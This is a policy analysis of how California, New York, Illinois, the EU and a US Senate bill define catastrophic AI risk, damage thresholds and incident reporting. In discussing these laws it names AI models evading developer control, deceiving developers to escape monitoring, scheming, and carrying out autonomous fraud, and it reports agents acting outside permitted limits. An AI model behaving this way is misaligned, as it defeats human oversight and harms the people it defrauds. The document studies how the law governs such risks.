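The list of crimes shrank at every stage. In March it included any crime requiring gross negligence, which could have covered a chatbot whose reckless medical advice killed patients. By July it excluded negligent crimes unless California classes them as serious or violent felonies. The enacted list has only four crimes, none of which covers a mistaken diagnosis. This settles the 2024 dispute over medical errors almost entirely in the critics' favor.

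The shorter list also drops some deliberate crimes that could cause $1 billion of damage, such as arson, which the July bill covered because California treats it as a serious felony. If a model controlling drones started a wildfire that destroyed 4,000 empty houses, the enacted clause would not apply unless the model had hacked or stolen the drones.

By contrast, the legislature explicitly made fraud a covered harm in SB 53 by including "theft by false pretense", which means getting someone's property by lying to them. An AI agent that finds victims, gains their trust and persuades them to send money fits this clause if nobody meaningfully supervises it. Critics of SB 1047 had said a definition should leave out this kind of crime.

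SB 53 covers autonomous fraud as a kind of harm, but its $1 billion threshold and single-incident requirement exclude nearly all of it. Even if a court treated every AI-related complaint in the FBI's 2025 figures as part of one incident, and every one involved an unsupervised frontier model, the $893 million total would still be too small. To qualify, a model would have to steal more than $1 billion in something close to a single event, perhaps by deceiving a bank or cryptocurrency exchange into making one transfer of that size.

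#### Loss of control

The third kind of conduct, evading the control of a developer or user, doesn't require a crime or a cyberattack. If a model escaped its developer's control and then started the wildfire, the damage could count. The clause is the closest SB 53 comes to a catch-all, but it covers only what a model does after evading control.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's catch-all clause, so it does not cover a human-directed attack on a power grid, or a faulty update that makes a model give lethal drug doses in 300 hospitals on the same day. In its findings, the legislature mentions "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, but the law's definition covers a malfunction only if the model evades control or commits a listed act.

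In return, developers got a list of harms that they can work through. In 2024, Anthropic and other critics had objected to the open-ended clause because its limits were unclear. The trade association objections to SB 53 that the committee quotes concern the revenue threshold, trade secrets, penalties and whistleblowers, not the list of harms.

### What the law excludes

Four exclusions narrow the definition further.

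The exclusion for public information covers model outputs that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore doesn't have to treat a chemistry textbook's contents as a catastrophic risk just because its model can recite them. The test in SB 1047 was whether an ordinary person could access the information. SB 53 instead tests whether the public version is similar in form, which works better for the hardest case, where a model assembles a working method from, for example, twenty published virology papers that are not substantially similar to the method itself. The committee similarly distinguishes a search engine that leads someone to information about deadly pathogens from a model that guides them through making one.

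The public source must be something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on another company's chatbot, even a small, old one. It's less clear whether an ordinary website counts as the source when it carries a model's answer. A developer would say it does, and the state would say the source is the model. This could matter a good deal as more of the web comes from models.

The exclusion applies only to information, so it offers nothing to a developer whose model steals money by itself.

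The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government," which includes lawful military and intelligence work. If a federal agency lawfully used a model to destroy $2 billion of an enemy's equipment, the developer would not have to plan for that as a catastrophe. Anthropic had asked for a similar exclusion in 2024, but only for military and intelligence operations. SB 53's exclusion covers any lawful federal activity, but not the activity of state agencies or foreign governments.

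Like SB 1047, SB 53 excludes harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution, though from the developer's activities rather than from the model itself.

Under SB 53, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property or loss of it. The law needs this exclusion because it counts intangible property, which includes shares. The exclusion covers only equity, so a fall in bond prices might still count. It also covers only a loss of value, so it would not apply to the theft of $1 billion of shares.

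### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, some of which involve much less harm than a catastrophe. The July bill would have required many more reports.

| Event | July 2025 | Enacted | Does someone have to be hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
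| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | If harm results | If harm results | No, property loss is enough |

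The most striking change is that a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody died or was injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the death or injury might come months later or never. SB 1047 had treated the theft of weights as a safety incident because it increases the risk of harm. The September committee analysis says the reporting system should help to identify potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", but the report of a theft may come only after someone has been harmed.

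Wiener had also agreed in July to require a report when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds that its developer had set. This requirement would have applied even without any harm, and it would have given the state the earliest warning. The enacted law does not include it.

SB 53 also leaves unclear how much harm makes a catastrophic risk "materialize". Suppose a group uses a model's expert help to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but it kills only 12. The developer could argue that the definition refers to a risk of more than 50 casualties, and that this did not happen. The state could answer that the danger was real and came about, and that the law requires a report of the resulting "harm" without setting a minimum. The state's reading fits the purpose of incident reports better, but the developer's is closer to how the definition works.

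On either reading, some harm must have occurred. Yet the committee gives the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of what developers must report to law enforcement immediately. If nobody had used the weapon yet, this discovery would not clearly be a critical safety incident under the enacted definition.

The reporting rules cover almost no diffuse damage. A developer might learn that unsupervised copies of its model had stolen $300 million from 100,000 people. Because nobody was hurt and no single incident came near $1 billion, it would not have to report the thefts unless the model had also deceived it in the way the law describes. The July wording would have required a report, whatever the amount, if the thefts resulted from a loss of control. Members of the public can also submit reports, but that channel too is set up for critical safety incidents, and the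 state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to review what they send.

### Whistleblowers

The thresholds also affect which employees the law protects. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

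Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that employees would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, when whistleblower law usually requires only a good-faith belief. This somewhat overstates the burden, because an employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof of it. But the danger must still be one the employee believes is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds that a model can break into payment systems may not know whether a single attack would cause $200 million in damage, which is below the threshold, or $2 billion, which is above it.

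According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Wiener accepted limits on these protections while bargaining with industry in the last weeks before the bill passed. The article says the law protects these employees only when they report problems that have already caused injury or death, or that threaten harm above the thresholds. It omits that SB 53 also protects them when they report that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, for instance by making false statements about its safety measures or ignoring its own framework, even if no damage results. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that all employees can most likely report violations through the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide.

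The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the mandatory reporting rules do. Its definition covers foundation models in general, not only frontier models, and includes unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in property damage or loss of any size. The broader definition helps determine which employees count as responsible for such incidents, and so who is protected, but it doesn't create a duty to report the incidents to the state. The drafters may have intended the difference, or they may have amended one definition and forgotten the other.

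### Changing the definition

The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Its review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can recommend a new compute threshold, or a test based on capabilities instead of compute, but the law does not require it or anyone else to review the definition of catastrophic risk, including the limits of $1 billion, 50 casualties and a "single incident".

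That falls short of the working group's advice that lawmakers build in ways to revise thresholds and replace metrics. The July bill also fell short, since it let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation but gave no similar power over the definition of harm. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Those summaries could show whether the definition is missing serious events, but only if developers report events they have no duty to report.

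Federal rules could change what developers report even if the definition stays the same. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the designated standard counts as complying with California's reporting rules. If that standard covered smaller financial losses, the developer would have to report them, and failing to do so would violate SB 53.

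The definition also limits what California's cities and counties can regulate. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It would apparently not override a city ordinance on scattered fraud, because such fraud is not a catastrophic risk under the law.

In May 2026, the legal research site Counsel Stack's copy of the state code had the same definition that Newsom signed, including the $1 billion threshold and the single-incident rule.

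## How New York and Illinois varied the definition

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before California's gave final approval to SB 53. The vote was 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, based on adding up the party counts in Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, kept SB 1047's term "critical harm".

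### New York's first definition

A critical harm was the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm. The harm also had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

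The crimes included every offense in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so they covered some that SB 53's list of four leaves out, such as arson by a model in control of drones. But the RAISE Act had no separate clause for cyberattacks, which counted only if the model ran them without meaningful human intervention, much as under SB 53.

The bill had no single-incident limit or other aggregation rule. It tied the damage to the developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model, so the natural reading is that all the qualifying damage from one release counts together. If unsupervised copies of a model stole $1,000 each from a million people over a year, the thefts would total $1 billion and be a critical harm. Casualties would also add up, for example if an unsupervised chatbot's grossly negligent medical advice seriously injured 100 patients in different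 towns. On this reading, the RAISE Act covered more diffuse damage than SB 53, though it did not cover ordinary phishing, which a human supervises.

The bill's strict causal test applied only to harm that an intervening human inflicted. The state would have had to show that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and that a different design, better security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Autonomous crimes would seldom involve an intervening human, so the test mattered mostly for weapons.

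If a model creates a 1 percent chance that terrorists will kill 10,000 people with a pathogen, its developer would argue that such an unlikely outcome is not a "probable consequence" of the release. On that reading, the definition would have missed the rare but enormous disasters that were the main reason for having it. The state would answer that the conduct only has to be reasonably foreseeable, and that courts often use "probable consequence" loosely. Mowshowitz saw the conditions as a strength, because a developer whose model met all of them would clearly have made a serious mistake.

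### The ban on release

The RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". "Deploy" included public release and the developer's own use of the model, except use for purposes such as training and testing. Even if no one had been hurt, the attorney general could seek an injunction, or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For a company that expects $4 billion a year from a model, $10 million is less than a day's revenue, so the threat of an injunction would have mattered much more.

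Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described the ban as a way to make companies follow their own policies. Without it, a developer could test a model, find an unreasonable risk, publish the result and release the model anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* explained that under the ban the developer would have to delay the release and work to reduce the risk.

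Both accounts tie the ban to the developer's own tests, and MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* likewise describes a ban on models that the developer "determines" to be too dangerous. The bill's text was stricter because the ban depended on whether the risk existed, so a company could have violated it even if its tests showed nothing wrong.

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for an "unreasonable risk", and so left the decision to the attorney general. This overstates the office's power, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a court, but the bill did lack that guidance. Suppose a model is worth $5 billion a year to its users, and everyone agrees it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that causes $50 billion in damage.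 The expected damage is $50 million a year, which looks small compared with the model's value. Someone who thinks no company should expose the public to such a chance of disaster would still call the risk unreasonable, and the bill gave no way to settle the disagreement.

A company has much less reason to fight over unclear wording in a definition that only triggers a report than in one that can stop a release. The RAISE Act also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which some critics called a burden. Mowshowitz replied that two sentences would be enough for a report. An unnecessary report takes a developer a few hours, but if a court wrongly blocks the $4 billion model for six months, the developer loses $2 billion and its customers go without the product.

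### New York adopts California's definition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to pass a second bill changing it, a process New York calls a chapter amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law.

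The negotiations support the view that companies resist bans more than reporting requirements. *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025) cites a person familiar with the negotiations, who said Hochul's draft removed both the ban and the duty to report security incidents. The final text requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours but does not include the ban. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

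The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced "critical harm" with SB 53's "catastrophic risk". It uses California's thresholds, single-incident rule, three kinds of conduct and exclusions without substantive change. This lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 51 and added harm from a model that evades control. Under the single-incident rule, a million separate thefts of $1,000 very probably no longer count. New York also adopted California's narrow list of critical safety incidents, and so dropped the 2025 text's duty to report any theft of a model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

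The remaining differences are in the provisions around the definition. New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also lacks California's instruction to interpret the law liberally, which weakens the case for treating a long series of thefts as a "single incident". New York's legislature had just replaced a definition without the single-incident limit, so a developer could argue that lawmakers added the limit deliberately.

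New York has more ways to revise its law, however. From 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends to the law. These can include changes to the $1 billion threshold, which California's annual review does not cover. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to collect reports of smaller thefts by AI agents, though a developer might challenge a rule that went so far beyond catastrophic risk.

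The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that New York's law would not go substantively further than SB 53. That conclusion is right about the definition but gives too little weight to the new office's powers.

Large developers must still follow their own safety frameworks, which preserves a weaker form of the ban. If a company's framework prohibits releasing models above a certain risk level, the company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for releasing one, or up to $3 million for later violations. But the company writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

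State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, has proposed a stricter rule in a new bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*. It would require the office to set minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028, and those standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on May 15, 2026. The bill would bring back an external standard, but with California's narrower definition of harm.

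### Illinois adds audits

Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two states' and gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date.

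Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the original RAISE Act had an audit requirement, but the version both houses passed in June 2025 did not.

Under the engrossed text of SB 315, audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal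 controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The audit depends on the definition because the framework describes how the developer looks for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could steal more than $1 billion in one attack and finds that it couldn't. The same model could still be capable of stealing $5,000 from each of 400,000 people in separate frauds, or $2 billion in total. If the developer reasonably treats these frauds as separate incidents, its framework doesn't have to cover them, and an auditor can correctly report full compliance.

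The audits could still help clarify the definition. Developers have to decide for themselves what "single incident" and "meaningful human oversight" mean, and outsiders rarely learn how they decided. An auditor who reads the internal assessments can find out whether a company ignored a danger by interpreting those terms too narrowly. But the law does not require auditors to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer with a dangerous model can pass the audit if it has followed the rules and its own framework.

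### A liability shield for the largest harms

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, used a similar definition to protect developers from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on February 4, provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill's definition closely followed the RAISE Act as passed in 2025, with several changes.

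| Part of the definition | RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | SB 3444 | Amended RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | At least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property" | At least $1 billion of damages to "rights in property" | More than $1 billion of "damage to, or loss of, property" |
| Aggregation rule | None | None | "Single incident" |
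| Crimes by an unsupervised model | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any requiring intent, recklessness or negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus cyberattacks |
| Extra test for harm by humans | Yes | No | No |
| Main effect | Ban on deployment, safety plans and reports | Protection from liability | Safety plans and reports, with audits in Illinois |

A broad definition of harm would have given developers more protection under SB 3444, whereas in a law that imposes duties it gives them more duties. Replacing "gross negligence" with "negligence" extended the protection to more crimes, and dropping the extra test for harm by humans made it easier to cover a terrorist attack with a weapon that the model helped to build.

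Causing more harm could also reduce a developer's liability. If a developer's carelessness let a model steal $900 million, the victims could sue under ordinary negligence law, and the developer might owe them the full amount. If the model stole $1.1 billion, the developer would owe nothing, provided it met the bill's conditions. The casualty threshold had the same effect, since a developer could be liable for 99 deaths but not for 100.

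A developer facing a ban or a reporting duty usually wants to show that the losses were small and unconnected. In a lawsuit under SB 3444, it would have wanted to show that they were large and connected, while the victims would have tried to keep the total below $1 billion.

The bill could have been especially harsh on victims of diffuse damage because it had no single-incident rule. A developer could have argued that a million separate thefts of $1,000 by its model made up one critical harm. If a court had agreed, each victim would have lost their $1,000 claim because the combined losses came to $1 billion.

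The conditions for this protection were weak. A developer had to follow its safety protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so on a literal reading it could stop monitoring for misuse the day after release and remain protected. It also did not need a new protocol or report if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

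Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not typically require proof of intent or recklessness when companies engage in highly dangerous activities. Weil, who had argued for strict liability in 2024, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

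This shield's threshold was far too low to justify on the grounds that lawsuits work poorly against disasters too large for any developer to pay for. The bill would also have protected a developer worth $20 billion from liability for a $5 billion loss, which the developer could pay for in full.

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which combined duties on catastrophic risk with liability for harm to children. Munis reports that a developer would have been liable if its model caused a single child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. That part of the bill covered individual harms that a billion-dollar threshold leaves out.

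SB 3444 never came to a vote in the Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that its committee deadline passed on May 22, 2026, and that the bill went back to the Assignments Committee the same day.

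## Definitions without a sum of money: the European Union and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Unlike the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, the European Union's AI Act has no damage threshold, and neither does a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Like the executive order of October 2023, the Act and the bill use words such as "serious" or "significant" instead of a sum of money. These words can cover harms that a billion-dollar threshold leaves out, but they make it harder for a developer to work out what the law covers.

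### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, requires such a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and to have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The effects must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

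High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This part of the definition compares models with each other and does not mention harm. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The European Commission can also designate a model below this compute threshold. *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists criteria for designation, such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

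The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" work somewhat like a counterfactual clause. If a small, old model can write a phishing email as well as a new one, the risk from phishing emails is hardly specific to the most advanced models. The risk from an agent that keeps up ten thousand separate conversations for weeks, and adapts to what each victim tells it, is more likely to qualify. SB 1047 would have kept comparing models with roughly the tools of early 2024. Under the AI Act, an ability may stop being "high-impact" once ordinary models have it, so a risk could drop out of the definition while still causing as much damage as before.

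It is also unclear whether a model can pose a systemic risk just because many people use it. Under Recital 111, either high-impact capabilities or reach would be enough. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission, proposes to measure reach by the number of people who interact with a model directly. Its example of a risk from reach is bias, which matters in any widely used model, even one that isn't at the frontier. If 50 million people used an unremarkable model that gave slightly worse advice to one ethnic group, the recital suggests that this could be a systemic risk. Article 3, which courts would give more weight than a recital, suggests that it isn't, because the bias has nothing to do with advanced capabilities.

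The AI Act is nevertheless much more open to diffuse damage than SB 53. SB 53's definition excludes losses spread over many events, while the potential to spread is one of the AI Act's requirements. The Act's wording therefore fits some concentrated disasters poorly, since a single nerve agent attack doesn't obviously spread across a value chain.

The Act also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which SB 53 does not do. In the earlier comparison, small thefts that are certain to happen and total $5 billion would therefore look worse under the Act than an unlikely $20 billion disaster, but only if the thefts count together as one harm, which the Act doesn't settle.

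### The Code of Practice

Developers get most of their practical guidance from a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the code, and that this will give them more legal certainty than other methods would. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

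The safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
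- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first three resemble the American lists but are broader. The cyber item covers a model that finds flaws or writes attack code for a human hacker. SB 53 covers this only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Harmful manipulation has no equivalent in the American state laws. It covers persuasion, deception and personalized targeting, particularly in long conversations with people who don't realize they are being influenced.

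Besides the four listed risks, a developer must draw up its own list of risks that could be systemic, starting from the Act's general categories. The code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to public mental health, privacy, economic security and democratic processes. The developer adds what it has learned from incidents, near misses and monitoring of its released models.

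It then has developers check whether each risk has the features of a systemic risk. Three features are essential and repeat the Act's definition. Six others count in favor, such as whether the risk grows with the model's reach, whether it can outpace countermeasures and whether a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm. Scattered fraud grows with the model's reach, but no few people or events cause disproportionate harm, so a developer could in good faith classify it either way.

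#### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For each of the four named risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For cyberattacks, a developer might define the first tier as explaining known methods, the second as helping an expert find new flaws, and the third as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer decides what safeguards each tier requires, adds a margin for error, and explains to the Commission's AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

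A signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this as a process that developers repeat until every identified risk is acceptable. The requirement amounts to a ban on release like the one in the original RAISE Act, except that the company chooses the standard.

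Stating damage in euros is optional. A developer may express its estimate as a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or it may describe the risk as "moderate". Two companies with similar models could therefore use quite different measures, and an outsider would struggle to compare their estimates.

The code makes two comparisons with other models that resemble proposals from the SB 1047 dispute. Under one, a model qualifies for lighter duties if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on the relevant benchmarks and has no other known feature that makes it more dangerous. Its developer need not, for example, give outside evaluators free access. This is close to Mowshowitz's idea of comparing new models with those already known to be safe. A reference model released after the code was published must have gone through a full risk assessment, which makes it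 harder for danger to build up through a series of small steps.

The other comparison exempts a developer from the code's security measures if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. SB 1047, by contrast, did not let a developer use a rival's covered model as an excuse.

### Serious incidents

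A "serious incident" under the Act requires far less harm than any American damage threshold. A single death is enough, and so is serious harm to one person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI system can lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". The code's deadlines for the first report run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

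| Event | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No separate rule |
| Theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| One death | 10 days | Reportable if it results from stolen weights or loss of control, or if a catastrophic risk materializes |
| Serious harm to property | 15 days | Generally reportable only if a catastrophic risk materializes, with a threshold of more than $1 billion |

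SB 53's usual deadline is 15 days.

The European rule works well for medical errors. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose wrong advice harmed 10,000 patients, the developer would have to report each death or serious injury once it learned that the chatbot had led to it. It could group similar incidents in one report and would have to describe any patterns it had found. Officials could notice the problem long before the total damage reached a billion dollars.

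The rule is less useful for small financial losses. Losing €300,000 of retirement savings is probably serious harm to property, while losing €1,000 probably isn't. The Act doesn't specify whether a million losses of €1,000 add up to serious harm, so a developer could argue that each loss is a minor incident it doesn't have to report.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the Commission's list of large-scale harms that the most advanced developers must address. The list includes the code's four harms and adds threats to fundamental rights, so a developer that addressed only those four would risk breaching its duties.

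In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to August 24. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) connects the 30 companies with safety measures instead, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

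The Commission also has stronger powers. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a spokesman told reporters on September 11, after OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits, that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it.

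A regulator with these powers can act before anyone has lost a billion dollars, which avoids the main problem with using a damage threshold for stop orders. But a company facing a recall would want to know exactly what threshold it had crossed. The August requests concern how developers manage risk and do little to clarify how large an impact must be to count as "significant".

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

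Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill in the U.S. Congress as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) presents the bill as a sign that both parties still wanted to address the biggest risks of AI, even as the White House warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The latest action listed in a June 2026 copy of the bill's record, wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

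The bill would create a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". An adverse AI incident is one that involves any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary, a terrorist group or another adversary of the US government
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
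- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators
- an attempt at any of these

No other American definition described so far covers competition or the labor market. Damage to either is usually diffuse. If a model makes 400,000 clerks redundant over three years, or lets one company drive its rivals out of business, nobody can say which day it happened. The bill still calls such damage an "incident", though the word normally means a single event.

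Parts of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill are loosely drafted. The clause on civil liberties joins its three items with "and", so a literal reading covers only a system that erodes all three. A court might well read them separately, because elsewhere the bill lists threats to competition and to civil liberties as distinct topics for evaluation. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", even if no harm results, so it would cover a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French.

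This breadth matters less than it would in SB 1047 because the definition doesn't determine which developers have duties. A developer must take part in the program if it trains a system with more than 10^26 operations, and must give the Secretary of Energy whatever is needed to run the tests, possibly including the model's weights. It may not deploy the system unless it complies, and the fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day. The definition only determines what the department tests for, so a broad one may lead to trivial tests that waste some time, but it doesn't make a company liable.

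The bill has no approval step and no pass mark, so a developer could release a model that did badly in every test. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless describes the bill as requiring developers to submit their models "for testing and approval before deployment". In practice, the Secretary could delay a release by continuing to ask for material. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. If Congress then required licenses based on the same definition, its loose wording would become a serious problem.

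FedScoop quotes Hawley as saying that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". That goal is realistic for scheming or cyberattacks, which evaluators can provoke in a laboratory. It is less realistic for the labor market, because a model's effect on wages depends on how many firms adopt it and what their workers do next. The department could test whether a model can do a clerk's job, but it would need economists and several years of data to find out whether the labor market had become less healthy.

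### The case for open definitions

An aggregation rule can add incidents together, but it can't help when there is no incident to add. Suppose that cloned voices become so convincing that banks stop trusting their customers on the telephone. If 50 million customers each lose an hour a year to extra identity checks, and an hour is worth $25, the cost is:

50,000,000 × $25 = $1.25 billion a year

Most of these customers never dealt with a fraudster. Their loss comes from a decline in trust, so even a definition with a generous rule on "multiple related incidents" would not cover it. Nor would it cover the harm from a model that slowly makes people worse at telling real news from invented news, or that leaves a whole industry dependent on one supplier.

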